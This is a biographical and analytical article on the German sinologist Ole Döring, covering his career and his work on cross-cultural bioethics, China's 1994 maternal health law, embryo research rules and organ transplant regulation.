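# Ole Döring: German sinologist and philosopher of Chinese bioethics and technology ethics

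## Training and career in Germany and China

Ole Döring (born 1965; often spelled Doering in English) is a German philosopher and sinologist who works on the ethics of medicine, biotechnology and technology in China and Europe. Sinology is the study of China through its language, texts, history and thought. His main field is bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. He spent most of his career at German universities and research institutes and became a professor at Hunan Normal University in Changsha, in southern China, around 2021.

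Döring's work on medical ethics led naturally to the ethics of technology, because the medicine he studied involved high technology from the start. His first project in China concerned human genetics, and his first book was *Technischer Fortschritt und kulturelle Werte in China* (Technical progress and cultural values in China), published in 1997. *Wandel und Selbstbesinnung* (Döring, 1997) surveyed the young Chinese debate on medical ethics, using genetic testing and therapy, organ transplants and machine-dependent treatment as examples of modern medicine. Fifteen years later he qualified as a university teacher at Karlsruhe, a technical university, and began to teach the ethics of technology there.

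Freie Universität Berlin's *CV* from 2016 is the most detailed record of his career and often gives the exact day or month. This makes it the better guide where other pages differ on a few dates and titles.

### Philosophy and Chinese studies, 1986 to 1996

Döring studied sinology and philosophy as equal majors at Tübingen from 1986 to 1990, then moved to Göttingen, where he added Japanese studies. His 1993 master's thesis, *Die Reichweite des kategorischen Imperatives* (The reach of the categorical imperative), dealt with Immanuel Kant's ethics. The categorical imperative is Kant's basic principle of morality, which says that people should act only on a rule that they could at the same time will everyone to follow. Kant held that it binds all rational beings, whatever their wishes or upbringing, so the question of its reach extends to China.

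From 1993 to 1996 he worked at Göttingen's sinology department on a comparison of the "good argument" in Chinese and German philosophy, with a fellowship from the state of Lower Saxony for the last part of that time. This interest continued in the method he proposed in 2001 for bioethics across cultures, which tests a moral claim by whether the argument for it is sound.

In 1996 Döring spent six months as a visiting scholar at Hong Kong University's Center of Asian Studies. The University of Kent's 2015 profile *Professor Ole Doring* dates the start of his work in Asia to this stay.

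### Hamburg and Bochum, 1996 to 2009

Döring, a Kant scholar, turned to medicine after the Dr. Helmut Storz Foundation and the Institute of Asian Affairs in Hamburg asked him in 1995 to explore the state of medical ethics in China, with a focus on human genetics, as he recalled in *Introducing a 'Thin Theory' for Cross-Cultural Hermeneutics in Medical Ethics* (Doering 2001). The Hamburg institute did research on contemporary Asia and published the journal *China aktuell*, in which many of his early articles appeared. He was a research fellow there from 1996 to 2002, and also designed projects, raised money for them and managed them.

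In his 1997 survey, Döring counted a handful of real experts on medical ethics in all of China, most of them self-taught in ethics. Only the Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing offered postdoctoral training in bioethics, and it had one postdoctoral researcher. On his visits he met scientists from the Chinese Human Genome Project who had set up a section on its ethical, legal and social implications. They were already working with scholars from the academy's bioethics programme, whom he also met. Döring wrote that both groups' earnestness excited him and their inadequate means shocked him. They also did not know how much open discussion the state would tolerate, especially on family planning and eugenics.

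By 2001 the project had grown from genetics to the whole of biomedical ethics, and from the People's Republic to a region stretching from Japan to Malaysia. Much of the work consisted of organising meetings. The first symposium was held in Hamburg in April 1998 and the second in Shanghai in October 1999, followed by a workshop on teaching medical ethics in Xi'an in September 2000. Döring described the Shanghai meeting to German scholars of Asia in *Bioethics Goes China* (2000) and edited its proceedings with Chen Renbiao. In 1998 he also worked with Anja Osiander on a six-month study of how German research on East Asia should modernise.

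He next sought to make cross-cultural bioethics a regular field of research in Germany. He spent six months of 2000 at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, which has a faculty of East Asian studies, helping to prepare a research group on the subject, and worked in that group from 2002 to 2006. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of university research, funded the group. *Bemerkungen zum Bedarf einer kulturübergreifenden Bioethik* (Döring 2004) dates the group's start to late 2002 and gives his own topic as the conceptions of the human being in Chinese bioethics.

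Bochum awarded him his doctorate, magna cum laude, on 18 June 2003 for a 2002 dissertation. The CV gives its English title as *Systematic Analysis and Topology of medical Ethics in cross-cultural Contexts*. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Curriculum vitae*, a German profile from 2015, the title is closer to "Systematic aspects of medical ethics in cross-cultural contexts". The byline of his 2001 article already lists a "Ph.D.", two years before the date in the CV. Döring published the thesis in 2004 as *Chinas Bioethik Verstehen* ("Understanding China's bioethics"), a 334-page book for general readers.

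From 2006 to 2009 Döring was back in Hamburg as a senior research fellow at the GIGA Institute of Asian Studies, the successor to his old institute. He was a principal investigator there on BIONET, an EU-funded collaboration between Chinese and European researchers on the ethical governance of biomedical research.

### Berlin and Karlsruhe, 2009 to 2016

In 2009 Döring became principal investigator and scientific director of the Sino-German Network for Public Health and Bioethics (SIGENET). The network was based at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital and medical school, in the Horst-Görtz-Institut, which studies the theory, history and ethics of the Chinese life sciences. The CV describes SIGENET as a platform for joint German and Chinese research and teaching across disciplines. Döring set its scientific agenda, raised its funds and led its team. The 2015 profile lists his directorship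 as ending that year, but the 2016 CV still includes it among his current positions. Going by the CV, he held it for at least seven years. Neither document mentions the network's partners, budget or results, so its size is unclear.

He also taught students in several fields during these years. Between 2004 and 2010 he gave seminars on Chinese society, culture and values at universities in Bremen, Hamburg, Lüneburg, Bochum, Potsdam and Berlin. Two of these seminars were for a law faculty. At the Charité he taught a seminar on whether ethics committees can deliver ethical review, and a course for medical students on the art of healing as a product of culture. In Bochum in 2010 he read the *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic on self-cultivation and good government, with students of Chinese philosophy.

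Meanwhile he was working towards a habilitation, the German qualification that follows the doctorate and entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university. It normally requires a second major thesis and a lecture before the faculty. Döring obtained his in philosophy from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) on 20 June 2012, with comparative philosophy as his recognised speciality (listed as "intercultural philosophy" in the 2015 profile). In his thesis he looked for an ethical constant, the "good order of life", that could guide the regulation of bioethics in both Germany and China. In his lecture he returned to the subject of his student days and compared Kant with Confucius, using humaneness as the example.

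Döring became a Privatdozent at Karlsruhe after his inaugural lecture on 13 May 2013. The title allows a scholar with a habilitation to teach at a German university, but does not by itself bring a professorship or a salary. His CV translates it loosely as "Adjunct Professor". He immediately taught two seminars on German and Chinese ideas of good practice in technology. KIT's *Privatdozent Dr. phil. Ole Döring*, an undated page of the philosophy department, still lists him among its staff.

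His one professorship at a German university ran from 1 April 2015 to 30 September 2016, at the institute of sinology of Freie Universität Berlin. He taught nine hours a week, and his classes went well beyond ethics to include premodern Chinese, the history of China from its beginnings to the Republic, population policy, research methods and the origins of Chinese philosophy. Two seminars were closer to his own interests, one on the debate over "Asian values" and one on what "Chinese science" is. He also supervised students up to doctoral level. His CV also lists him as a lecturer in Chinese philosophy at the university's institute of philosophy, but the institute's website now lists him among its former staff.

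### Posts in China

Hunan Normal University in Changsha made Döring a visiting professor in 2004, long before he became a professor in the city. "Normal" translates the Chinese *shifan* and indicates that the university began by training teachers. Some English pages call it "Shifan University", which can look like a different institution.

In Hong Kong he became an honorary professor at the Polytechnic University in 2015 and an academic adviser to one of its departments in 2016. Universities give the title of honorary professor to outside scholars with whom they want to maintain ties, usually without regular employment. His unit there was the General Education Center, which offers courses outside students' main subjects. Freie Universität Berlin's *Ole Döring*, a notice about a research stay in September 2016, calls him a "Visiting Professor" of the Polytechnic University, but this report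 follows his CV, which has "Honorary Professor". The stay was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where he planned to develop a programme in Chinese philosophy and give public lectures on what the classics mean today.

Döring moved to a full post in mainland China about five years later. Table.Media's profile *Ole Doering* (22 March 2023) reported that he had been professor of comparative cultural studies in Changsha for two years, so he started in about 2021. He was evidently drawn there partly by the standing of his subject. "Hardly anyone in Germany is interested in philosophy," he told the outlet, adding that people at all levels of society in China respect it. He also wanted more Germans to study in China and experience the freedom of research there, "especially as a foreigner". That remark concerns the position of a foreign guest, whereas two decades earlier he had described Chinese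 colleagues who needed courage to discuss state policy at all.

Döring probably still holds the Changsha post in late 2026, but the latest dated evidence for it is the 2023 profile. *Ole Döring*, an undated entry in a directory of researchers on Asia, lists him as both full professor for comparative studies at Hunan Normal University and Privatdozent for the philosophy of culture and technology at Karlsruhe. The two roles are compatible, since a Privatdozent need not have his main job at the university where he teaches.

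### Advisory roles and the 2009 award

Chinese institutions began seeking Döring's advice within a few years of his first visits. In 2000 the National Human Genome Center in Shanghai appointed him foreign adviser on bioethics for its work on the ethical, legal and social implications of genome research, and in 2001 Dalian Medical University made him a special academic adviser. The Asian Bioethics Association elected him its representative for Western Europe in 2002. He had joined the scientific advisory board of the German-Chinese Society for Medicine in 1999 as its member for medical ethics. In 2007 he joined a working group on the international dimensions of bioethics in UNESCO's German section, and in 2015 the advisory committee of a University of Kent project on scientific accountability in China.

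Companies also consulted Döring. His CV lists an unpublished review of China's prospects as a biomedical hub, written in 2001 for a consultation by the drug maker Aventis, and a contribution to the 2002 sustainability report of the Danish diabetes company Novo Nordisk. Both firms had a commercial interest in the field whose ethics he was studying. In the same years he wrote about Chinese medicine and biotechnology for newspapers such as the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and *Die Zeit*.

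Döring's best-known honour is the Outstanding Contributions Award in Medical Ethics, which the Chinese journal *Yixue yu Zhexue* (Medicine and Philosophy) gave him in 2009. According to the University of Kent, he was the first European to receive an award from the journal. In 1997 he had criticised the journal, which first appeared in Dalian in 1985, writing that it was only hesitantly giving up a dogmatic "dialectical materialism", the official Marxist philosophy, and that ethical questions were not at its centre. He nevertheless became one of its co-editors in 2004. Because the award came from close colleagues, it reflects the trust he had won among Chinese medical ethicists more than an independent judgement of his work.

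## Do China and Europe share a moral foundation?

Döring holds that Chinese and Europeans do not differ seriously in their basic moral assumptions, and that much of what looks like a clash between their cultures is a disagreement found within each. This makes him a universalist, someone who thinks some moral claims hold for people of every culture. His opponents defend culturalism, the view that moral norms get their validity from a particular culture and that nobody can judge them from outside it.

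Döring makes the factual claim that people in China and Europe share moral assumptions. He also argues, much more carefully, that no norm becomes valid merely by belonging to a tradition. This second claim is about justification and could be true even if the first were false.

### Why tradition does not justify a norm

The argument is clearest in Doering's 2001 article on a "thin theory" for bioethics across cultures. There he defines culture as "a totality of the products of human spiritual activity" that have intrinsic value, at least for certain people in certain circumstances. From there he reasons roughly as follows:

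1. Culture in this sense includes foot-binding and female circumcision as well as medicine and ethics.
2. So the fact that a norm belongs to a culture does not show that the norm is good.
3. Anyone who wants to impose a norm on others must therefore give a further argument for it.
4. Whether that argument convinces is what counts in ethics, and its place of origin does not.

The definition is deliberately neutral because building moral approval into the word "culture" would settle the question in advance. Döring takes his account of what culture should become from Albert Schweitzer, the Alsatian physician and theologian, who saw its essence in the ethical completion of the individual and of society. Döring finds this close to the Confucian idea of culture, *wen*. He also thinks that local circumstances help determine how a norm applies, and that traditions offer ideas for solving new problems.

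Döring made this point more sharply in *Bemerkungen zum Bedarf einer kulturübergreifenden Bioethik*, a research report in the journal *ASIEN* in October 2004. Suppose a lord claims a right to keep serfs because his tradition recognises it. If recognition were enough, Döring argues, abolishing serfdom could only count as an attack on culture, which is absurd. It would also make no sense to criticise a nation for breaking norms that it had itself declared. Both cases require a distinction between how a norm arose and whether it is valid. The abolitionists surely drew on their own culture too, as a culturalist might reply, but this supports Döring's argument, because people cannot decide between serfdom and the case against it by appealing to a tradition that contains both.

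The resulting universalism is modest. Döring leaves open what the true and the good ultimately are, and asks people only to accept that improvement is a meaningful goal and that reasons should decide disputes. He keeps the word "dignity" as what Kant called a regulative idea, one that guides thinking without having fixed content. People can interpret the word differently and still use it to mark something as worth protecting for its own sake.

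*Chinas Bioethik verstehen* (2004) adds a reason why culture cannot be the final authority in ethics. According to the publisher's summary, Döring's book argues that every ethics starts from recognising the other person as the sovereign author of ethical designs, and so as a creator of culture. If people make their culture, they can also revise it, and a visitor who treats a Chinese doctor merely as an example of Chinese culture fails to recognise that doctor as an author.

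Döring applied the same test to the school that wants a distinct Asian bioethics. His CV lists "A Confucian Asian Ethos?", a 2006 essay on the essentials of East Asian bioethical culture. It is probably the review that Springer quotes on its page for Qiu's *Bioethics: Asian Perspectives*, since the essay and the quoted review both appeared in volume 25 of the same journal. Döring welcomed the book as a chance to discuss the school's achievements in detail. But he wrote only that its approach "is said to be" nourished by East Asian traditions, which leaves the school to prove that it is.

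### Kant beside Confucius and Mencius

Döring draws on his reading of Kant to answer an objection that could be raised here, that an appeal to reason and dignity is simply European philosophy under a neutral name. His essay on culture and ethics under globalisation, in *Die Peripherie im Denken* (Döring, 2005), describes a "Kantian turn" away from treating ethics as a fixed part of reality and towards the person who judges. He complains that relativists ignore this turn and so mistake Kant's reflection on the conditions of moral thinking for dogmatic metaphysics. On this reading, Kant offers a question that people anywhere can ask about their own rules of action, rather than a European list of moral facts.

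The word "autonomy" causes confusion because it has two meanings. For Kant it meant self-legislation, in which people bind themselves to the categorical imperative. In English-language bioethics it usually means a patient's freedom to choose. Döring considers these categorically different and suggests that people in cross-cultural discussions drop the word and name the idea they mean. Confucians often attack autonomy as selfish individualism. That criticism has some force against a bare right to choose, but it doesn't apply to Kant's idea, which includes duties to others from the start.

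Döring draws on Mencius, a Confucian thinker of the fourth century BC whom the school ranks second only to its founder. The 2005 essay opens with a passage in which Mencius teaches that a man who extends his goodness to others can protect the whole world, while one who does not cannot protect even his wife and child. Döring pairs it with Hannah Arendt's remark that people lose their human rights first of all by losing the place in the world that gives their opinions weight. He does not explain the connection, but presumably it is that care begins in the family and has to extend outwards, so a good Confucian cannot set the family against humanity. The 2001 article presents Confucius, alongside Socrates, as a teacher of humility about what one believes one knows.

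These readings draw on passages that suit the argument. They show that a Confucian can be a universalist without borrowing from Europe, which is enough to refute the claim that Confucianism and universalism are incompatible, but they do not show that most Confucians have been universalists.

### Understanding before judging

Döring wants bioethicists to understand a foreign practice before they judge it. For him, this means grasping what the other person is saying, sympathising with what that person may be trying to say, and assuming in advance that it makes sense. He warns, for example, that translating the Chinese *yousheng*, roughly "bearing well", as "eugenics" partly condemns the practice before it has been understood. He gives the same warning about translating *anlesi*, "peaceful death", as "euthanasia".

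*Bemerkungen* sets out an order of work in which the researcher first describes the practice or law, then explains it through the interests, institutions and politics around it, and only then asks whether the people involved really draw on a tradition and whether their use of it is sound. Broad concepts such as "Asian values" come last, if at all. The Shanghai symposium of 1999 followed a similar principle. Marckmann, reviewing *Advances in Chinese Medical Ethics* (2008), explains that the forty papers in the symposium's proceedings were meant mainly to document Chinese debates, and that participants discussed ten cases from medical practice on the last day. Marckmann calls the volume valuable material for asking whether a universal morality exists. The volume could hardly answer that question, because its editors had put documentation before evaluation.

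The Bochum research group on cross-cultural bioethics extended this method beyond China. Its projects also covered Japan, South Korea, Buddhism, Islam, informed consent and "Western" bioethics, and their common theme was the idea of the human being. Members were meant to approach each region without prejudice and talk directly with the people they studied, which the group called a dialogue at eye level. In December 2003 the group held an international conference on cloning in Bochum. Its members held different views of culture. Döring notes that Walter Schweidler and Thomas S. Hoffmann, who ran the project on Western bioethics, sorted positions into a "culture of norms" and a "culture of utility", regardless of national borders.

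Döring's scheme requires judgement as well as understanding. He insists that anyone who wants to interfere with another person's life, integrity or wellbeing must prove in a fair and open procedure that the action is legitimate. His examples are abortion and the withdrawal of treatment. This is a substantial moral rule, and he asks all parties to accept it at the outset.

### The case for a distinct Confucian or Asian bioethics

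The Japanese philosopher Hyakudai Sakamoto distinguished most sharply between East and West. In a passage that *Why East/West dichotomy is wrong* (2006) quotes and disputes, he wrote that in many Asian countries "the sense of 'human rights' is very weak and foreign" and people value the welfare of their whole community above individual interests. He concluded that Asian bioethics should grow from Asia's own ethos. Döring cites Sakamoto's position as a prime example of a concept too broad to be useful.

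Qiu Renzong, the senior figure of Chinese bioethics, grants that cultures share rules such as "do not kill the innocent" and "do not steal", but denies that these amount to a universal ethics, because each culture interprets them differently. He says that Confucians do not count fetuses among the innocent, while Buddhists count all animals, and that for Confucians "stealing books is not stealing". His argument challenges Döring's modest universalism, because people who agree on a word like "dignity" may understand it very differently.

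Other defenders start from the family. Michael Tai, a Taiwanese bioethicist, argues that in a Confucian society the individual's wishes do not settle a medical decision. Tai (2013) describes the individual as only "a smaller self that is a part of a larger self" and says the larger self makes the final decision. Julia Tao bases this idea on the claim that the family is real in its own right and its good is more than the sum of its members' goods. But she proposes that patient, family and physician decide together, with the patient seen as a member of the family. Ruiping Fan goes further and argues that Kantians misunderstand human beings, who in his view need ritual and family to live morally at all.

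Döring replied with a practical question in the 2001 article. Even if Asians do value the family more highly, what should a doctor in Shanghai do with this information when only one person can sign the consent form? In every country he had studied, that person was the patient or a guardian. In *Bemerkungen* he criticized "family autonomy" more harshly. He argued that when relatives disagree, it means in practice that the father or the village head decides, and that it assumes this authority is competent, independent and concerned for the patient. The objection is strong against letting the family overrule the patient, but weaker against Tao's model, which keeps the patient in the discussion. The person who signs the form also may not be the one who made the decision.

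Schmidt, another contributor to the volume in which Tao and Fan appear, observes that doctors in southern Europe tend to inform the family and deceive the patient, much as doctors do in China. This is also evidence that the family's role varies within Europe rather than dividing East from West.

### Engelhardt's argument from missing premises

That volume, which Döring reviewed in 2008, was *Global Bioethics: The Collapse of Consensus*, edited by the American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. In his introduction, Engelhardt (2005) argues against a common bioethics without relying on any particular view of Asia. He argues that people disagree about abortion, euthanasia and the distribution of resources because they start from different basic premises and accept different rules of moral evidence. Even people who acknowledge the same goods rank them differently. Anyone defending one ranking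 must then assume what they set out to prove, reason in a circle, or appeal to further premises without end.

Engelhardt allows that a correct morality may exist and denies only that secular argument can identify it for everyone. He also argues that consensus seems more common than it is because governments appoint like-minded people to ethics commissions, who then agree. He points out that UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics affirms the equal dignity of all human beings but leaves open whether embryos are among them.

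His contributors met in Houston, Palermo and Rathnew, Ireland, between 2001 and 2004. They argued amiably but reached no substantive moral agreement. Only a dozen scholars took part, and the editor who reported the result had long expected it, but their experience suggests that dialogue alone may not produce agreement.

### Roetz's defence and the case of the embryo

The sinologist Heiner Roetz, Döring's colleague in the Bochum group, answered the culturalists in "The End of Ethical Universalism?", an essay in Sitter-Liver's *Universality*, the proceedings of a 2007 Swiss colloquium. His main test was research that destroys human embryos, which both sides have written about enough to allow a direct comparison.

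The argument for permitting embryo research begins with Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, who wrote that birth is the beginning of a human being and death the end. Qiu concludes that for Confucians, and for the great majority of Chinese, "an embryo is not a human being", because it lacks consciousness and cannot take part in social life. On this view, research on an embryo does not kill anyone. Lee Shui-chuen, a Confucian bioethicist in Taiwan, also holds that being human depends on interacting within a moral community. When old people can interact only minimally, if at all, Lee leaves it to their families to decide whether to uphold their moral status.

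Roetz replies from within the same tradition. Mencius taught that the beginnings of morality are innate, and that even someone who behaves like an animal keeps this moral nature. Being human would then depend on the potential for moral life, not on what a person has achieved, and an embryo could have full dignity on good Confucian grounds. Roetz also points out that Xunzi's sentence comes from a discussion of the lifelong duty to cultivate oneself and was never meant to limit responsibility. His reading of Xunzi is persuasive. His use of Mencius is more adventurous, because Mencius was discussing people who behave badly and Roetz himself extends the argument to embryos.

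The permissive view is also found outside China. Christians long held that the soul enters the body some time after conception, and Roetz sees secular versions of this doctrine among Western scientists who defend embryo research. He also cites Jens Schlieter, who found that Buddhist ethicists in Thailand, Singapore and Sri Lanka contradict nearly all the classical texts when they approve such research. Schlieter thinks the ethicists adapted to governments that had already chosen to promote the technology.

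Döring approached the same case through policy. In 2004 he found that China gave embryos no special protection from destructive research, but he concluded in *Bemerkungen* that this revealed very little about Chinese culture. He argued that economic and population policy explained the rules well enough, and that hardly any country outside Germany had different ones. He considered the embryo a less urgent subject for people living in poverty and oppression than for prosperous Germans, and thought it cynical to glorify such need as a cultural trait. He also noticed that life scientists in China, Korea, the United States and England defended the research in strikingly similar terms. Roetz similarly suggests that a Buddhist geneticist may have more in common with a Christian colleague than with a Buddhist monk.

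Roetz and Döring agree closely on culture, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. They worked in the same group, Roetz calls Döring's 2004 book the best account of the Chinese debate, and Döring later co-edited a volume in Roetz's honour. They differ more in what they want from ethics. Roetz wants a dialogue that ends in consent, and he tests a norm by whether everyone it might affect could accept it. Döring's thin theory has the more limited aim of promoting understanding. On the embryo, Roetz asks what kind of being it is. Döring, in the 2005 essay, is drawn to a Chinese humanism concerned with the character and duties of the person who acts, which he contrasts with a bioethics that ranks entities by status. Under this humanist approach, a researcher has to justify destroying an embryo even if nobody can say exactly what an embryo is.

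### Where the sides part

The sides disagree about whether an argument can bind people who do not accept its premises. Döring believes "the old idea of a sound argument" works across cultures. Engelhardt thinks people with different rules of evidence will not agree on which arguments are sound.

Döring's best evidence is the diversity within each culture, and it is strong evidence against Sakamoto and Qiu. If Mencius and Xunzi support different conclusions, and Christians have changed their minds about when a human life begins, then appeals to "Chinese culture" and "Christian culture" cannot settle the status of the embryo. The Chinese bioethicist Nie Jing-Bao, whose work Döring singled out for praise, also calls the idea of a single Chinese medical ethics a myth. But this diversity is not evidence against Engelhardt, who expects deep disagreement inside every society and can treat the disputes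 about embryos within Germany and China as further unresolved disagreements.

Döring's position has some historical support. Roetz reports that the older Christian view of the soul became untenable after scientists discovered the human egg cell, so at least one moral tradition has given way to evidence from outside it. The change did not last everywhere, since scientists later revived the idea of a delayed beginning in secular form. Despite his title, Engelhardt also concedes that people who disagree about the good may still agree that it is evil to use force on peaceable people without their consent. That comes close to Döring's rule that whoever interferes with another must justify it. But it doesn't settle the dispute over the embryo, which is about whether an embryo is one of the others whom the rule protects.

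The factual claim, that Chinese and Europeans share their basic moral assumptions, has weaker support than the claim about justification. In the interview that Roetz quotes, Qiu speaks for the great majority of Chinese without citing a survey. The Chinese WHO representative Mao Xin did cite a survey to show a cultural preference for the good of society, but the respondents were geneticists. Döring objected in 2005 that nobody had informed the Chinese public about these matters and asked for its opinion. The objection is fair, but it also applies to him. He lists beliefs he heard from German colleagues, among them that the individual counts for less in East Asia and that nobody there resists eugenics, and declares them all false without giving figures.

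Bioethicists still disagree about whether to look for a single moral foundation. In *Lessons from li*, Jecker and Chung (2025) draw on *li*, the Confucian virtue of ritual propriety, to propose a "pluriversal" bioethics, which makes room for several moral worlds without judging them all by the standards of one. Döring could welcome *li* as a source of good ideas about how doctors should treat patients and families, but he would still want a reason for each recommended practice other than that it is Confucian.

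## How China regulates biomedicine, and whether Europeans should cooperate

Döring argues that politics explains China's embryo rules better than culture does. He bases this view on years of reading Chinese regulations, mostly between 1998 and 2006. He found that the law alone is a poor guide to what happens in Chinese medicine. Doctors and scientists may accept a norm before the state makes it law, and the state may issue rules it cannot enforce. He worked mainly from legal texts, Chinese journals, press reports and conversations with leading researchers. These sources show what lawmakers intended and what experts argued about, but rarely how many hospitals complied.

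### The "eugenics law" of 1994

China's Law on Maternal and Infant Health Care took effect in June 1995 and set off an international dispute among geneticists. The 1993 draft had "eugenics" in its title and aimed to reduce "inferior births". Newton Morton, a geneticist at Southampton, called the law indistinguishable from those of the Nazis and wanted to take the 1998 world congress of genetics away from Beijing. The British Genetical Society called for a boycott and suspended its membership of the federation that organised the congress.

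In *„Eugenik“ und Verantwortung*, Döring (1998) compared the Chinese text of the law with the official English version that most critics had read. He found that the translators had rendered *yingdang*, a mild "ought to", as "shall". Under Article 16, couples with a serious disease ought to follow medical advice. Döring considered this a plain rule of prudence, but the translation made it a command. Under Article 18, doctors advise a termination after certain prenatal findings. Critics took this to mean compulsory abortion, but Article 19 requires the signed consent of the person concerned or a guardian.

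Döring still thought the law seriously flawed. Under Article 10, people with certain grave genetic diseases could marry only if both partners agreed to long-term contraception or sterilisation. He expected officials to push couples towards sterilisation, because the state had promised to pay and a single operation costs less than contraceptive injections, which also need constant supervision. Article 38 defined the diseases partly by whether a person could live independently, but for someone with Down's syndrome that depends heavily on the support available. It was also unclear whether Huntington's disease counted, since symptoms may not appear until about the age of fifty. Local doctors would have to decide what was "serious", and Döring doubted that anyone was qualified to hold so much power.

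He also examined the claim that the law expressed Chinese culture. In a survey by Mao Xin and Dorothy Wertz, more than half of Chinese geneticists agreed that counselling should reduce the number of harmful genes in the population, compared with fewer than 10% in Western countries. Döring replied that the question encouraged agreement and that poor professional training explained the answers better than an "oriental tradition" did. He also pointed out that local officials and doctors in China objected to the central government interfering in their work.

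Other critics were less reassured by the wording. *Population policy and eugenics in China*, a commentary from before the law took effect, objected that China's record of coercive birth control made the promise of consent hard to believe. The historian Frank Dikötter, in *'Throw-Away Babies'*, saw better access to genetic counselling but also "worrying signs of official efforts to curb individual rights". A more accurate translation does not answer these objections, which concern what officials would do with the law. Döring conceded part of the point, noting that the local rules on health and marriage that governed practice were often harsher.

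The congress went ahead in August 1998 with 1,958 participants from 54 countries. After long negotiations, the Chinese hosts allowed an evening workshop on eugenics. Its participants agreed that informed choice should be the basis of all genetic counselling on reproduction and that states should not use genetic technology to coerce people. At the same time, news came that the health ministry was suspending Article 10 and would issue "explanations" strengthening informed consent. Even Morton praised the workshop's statement.

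Döring saw this as a success for fair, scientific criticism over boycott. He had helped draft the statement, so he was hardly neutral, and the ministry had not yet published its explanations. He also warned that such concessions would remain cosmetic until conditions in Chinese health care improved. In *Eugenics and China*, a short English piece from the same year, he asked foreign critics to be careful about whom they addressed and to make sure their comments were justified.

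### The Hamburg volumes and the teaching of ethics

Eugenics was also a recurring theme in *Chinese Scientists and Responsibility* (1999), Döring's edition of fifteen papers from the Hamburg symposium of April 1998. The reviewer for *The China Quarterly* praised the Hamburg institute for holding the meeting and called the volume "provocative", though too diverse to summarise easily. The reviewer noted that the Western authors, with Nazi Germany in mind, seemed to urge the Chinese to learn from the German experience. The historian Sheila Faith Weiss subtitled her paper "A cautionary tale for contemporary China?" The Chinese authors acknowledged the warning but had their own understanding of how individual and collective wellbeing relate.

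Marckmann thought even more highly of *Advances in Chinese Medical Ethics* (2002), believing that its importance could not be overestimated. He agreed with the editors that the collection was evidence that the situation was improving. It is good evidence that more Chinese scholars were debating medical ethics, but it offers little evidence of whether patients fared better.

Döring's interest in teaching follows from this gap between debate and practice. According to the subtitle of *Bildung und Ethik* (Döring, 2000), Chinese medical ethics reveals the limits of the state's ability to plan initiative and responsibility. A book he edited in 2002 distinguished "education of ethics" from "moral preaching". In *Teaching Medical Ethics in China* he addressed the complaint that theoretical debate about moral principles is impractical for people who train doctors. Teaching matters for regulation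 because a consent form protects a patient only if the doctor understands why the patient may refuse.

### Researchers who asked for rules

By 2003 China was quickly adopting international standards of medical ethics. In "China's struggle for practical regulations in medical ethics", a policy review in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, Döring cautioned that the country might not be ready for the standards it claimed to have adopted. It had to reform its economy and institutions while introducing modern education and international legal standards. Although a policy review can identify such a mismatch, it cannot measure its extent.

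Some of the pressure for regulation came from the scientists it would bind. Döring examined their motives in *Chinese Researchers Promote Biomedical Regulations* (2004), which covers genetics, stem cells, cloning and reproductive medicine. *Zwischen moralischem Rubikon und rechtlichem Limes* (Döring, 2004) tells the story of one of them, the embryologist Sheng Huizhen, who returned from the United States to Shanghai in 2001 to do research that American rules prevented her from doing at the National Institutes of Health. She promptly pressed for ethical guidelines, and a group of ethicists at Shanghai's genome centre drafted them. Their draft allowed her to fuse human cell nuclei with rabbit eggs, while a rival draft from Beijing prohibited it.

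The Shanghai government recognised the local draft, and scientists then used it to certify their work as ethical when they published. This is Döring's clearest example of a norm that took effect before any national law. It also shows why researchers might want regulation, since rules can help them publish in foreign journals as well as restrict their work. Wang, a Chinese bioethicist who also advocated regulation, reported in the Eubios Ethics Institute's *Discussion on Stem Cell Research* that the ministries had still not acted a year after receiving proposed guidelines, and said, "We feel somewhat angry now."

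National rules followed in July 2003 for fertility clinics and in January 2004 for stem cell research. Döring translated both. The fertility rules prohibited surrogacy, reproductive cloning and sex selection without a medical reason, and required clinics to set up ethics committees. The stem cell guidelines let scientists study embryos for up to 14 days but barred them from implanting research embryos in a human or an animal. They also banned combining human gametes (eggs or sperm) with those of other species. That ban may not have covered Sheng's work, which used nuclei from human body cells.

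Döring described two boundaries in Chinese thinking about the embryo. The moral one, which he called a "Rubicon", is crossed when someone implants an embryo after altering its natural constitution. The legal one, the "limes" (a Roman frontier), is birth, when full legal protection begins. Between the two, couples and researchers had wide discretion. He found that China had no independent ethical oversight, developed civil society or strong moral authority outside the Communist Party to protect the embryo in practice.

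His account of researchers' moral views is thinner than his account of the rules. It relies heavily on conversations in May 2004 with Sheng and with Lu Guangxiu, who ran a fertility clinic in Changsha. Sheng held that human life deserves protection from fertilisation onward, while Lu regarded the embryo in its first two weeks as tissue, though not tissue that anyone could use at will.

### Organ transplants

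China's health ministry issued provisional regulations on organ transplants that took effect on 1 July 2006. They banned the sale of organs, limited transplants to registered hospitals and required an ethics committee to approve every operation. In *Steering between Humanitarian Medicine and the Commodity Market*, Döring (2006) compared the regulations' 47 articles with press reports and Chinese studies of the transplant business.

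Döring described a chaotic transplant sector. About 500 Chinese hospitals were listed as performing liver transplants, compared with 100 in the United States, and some hired visiting surgeons for short assignments but could not care for patients afterwards. One Beijing hospital could not trace 52% of its registered donors when they died. Would-be donors also needed the signatures of all their close relatives. Döring concluded that scandals and bad administration probably discouraged donation more than traditional values did. He had shown the same preference for practical explanations in 1998.

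Döring was uneasy about the consent rule, which he quoted as requiring written agreement from donors "or their relatives", because it left unclear whose will counted. He accepted that a family's agreement might protect a vulnerable donor, but only if the relatives cared solely about the donor's wellbeing.

The use of executed prisoners' organs posed the hardest problem. According to Döring, the consent rule covered executed criminals as well as ordinary citizens, but a US commission on China complained in *Provisions Issued on Organ Transplants, Fail to Address Executed Prisoners* (2006) that the new rules gave no guidance on prisoners' organs. He reported the ministry's statement that most organs came from ordinary citizens and only a small number from prisoners who had consented. He contrasted this with David Matas and David Kilgour's investigation into alleged organ harvesting from Falun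 Gong practitioners, and thought their evidence overwhelmingly supported at least the gist of the accusations. *Official word on Chinese transplants*, a BioEdge report on reforms that vice-minister Huang Jiefu had described in *The Lancet*, also contradicted the ministry, putting the share of organs from executed prisoners above 90%.

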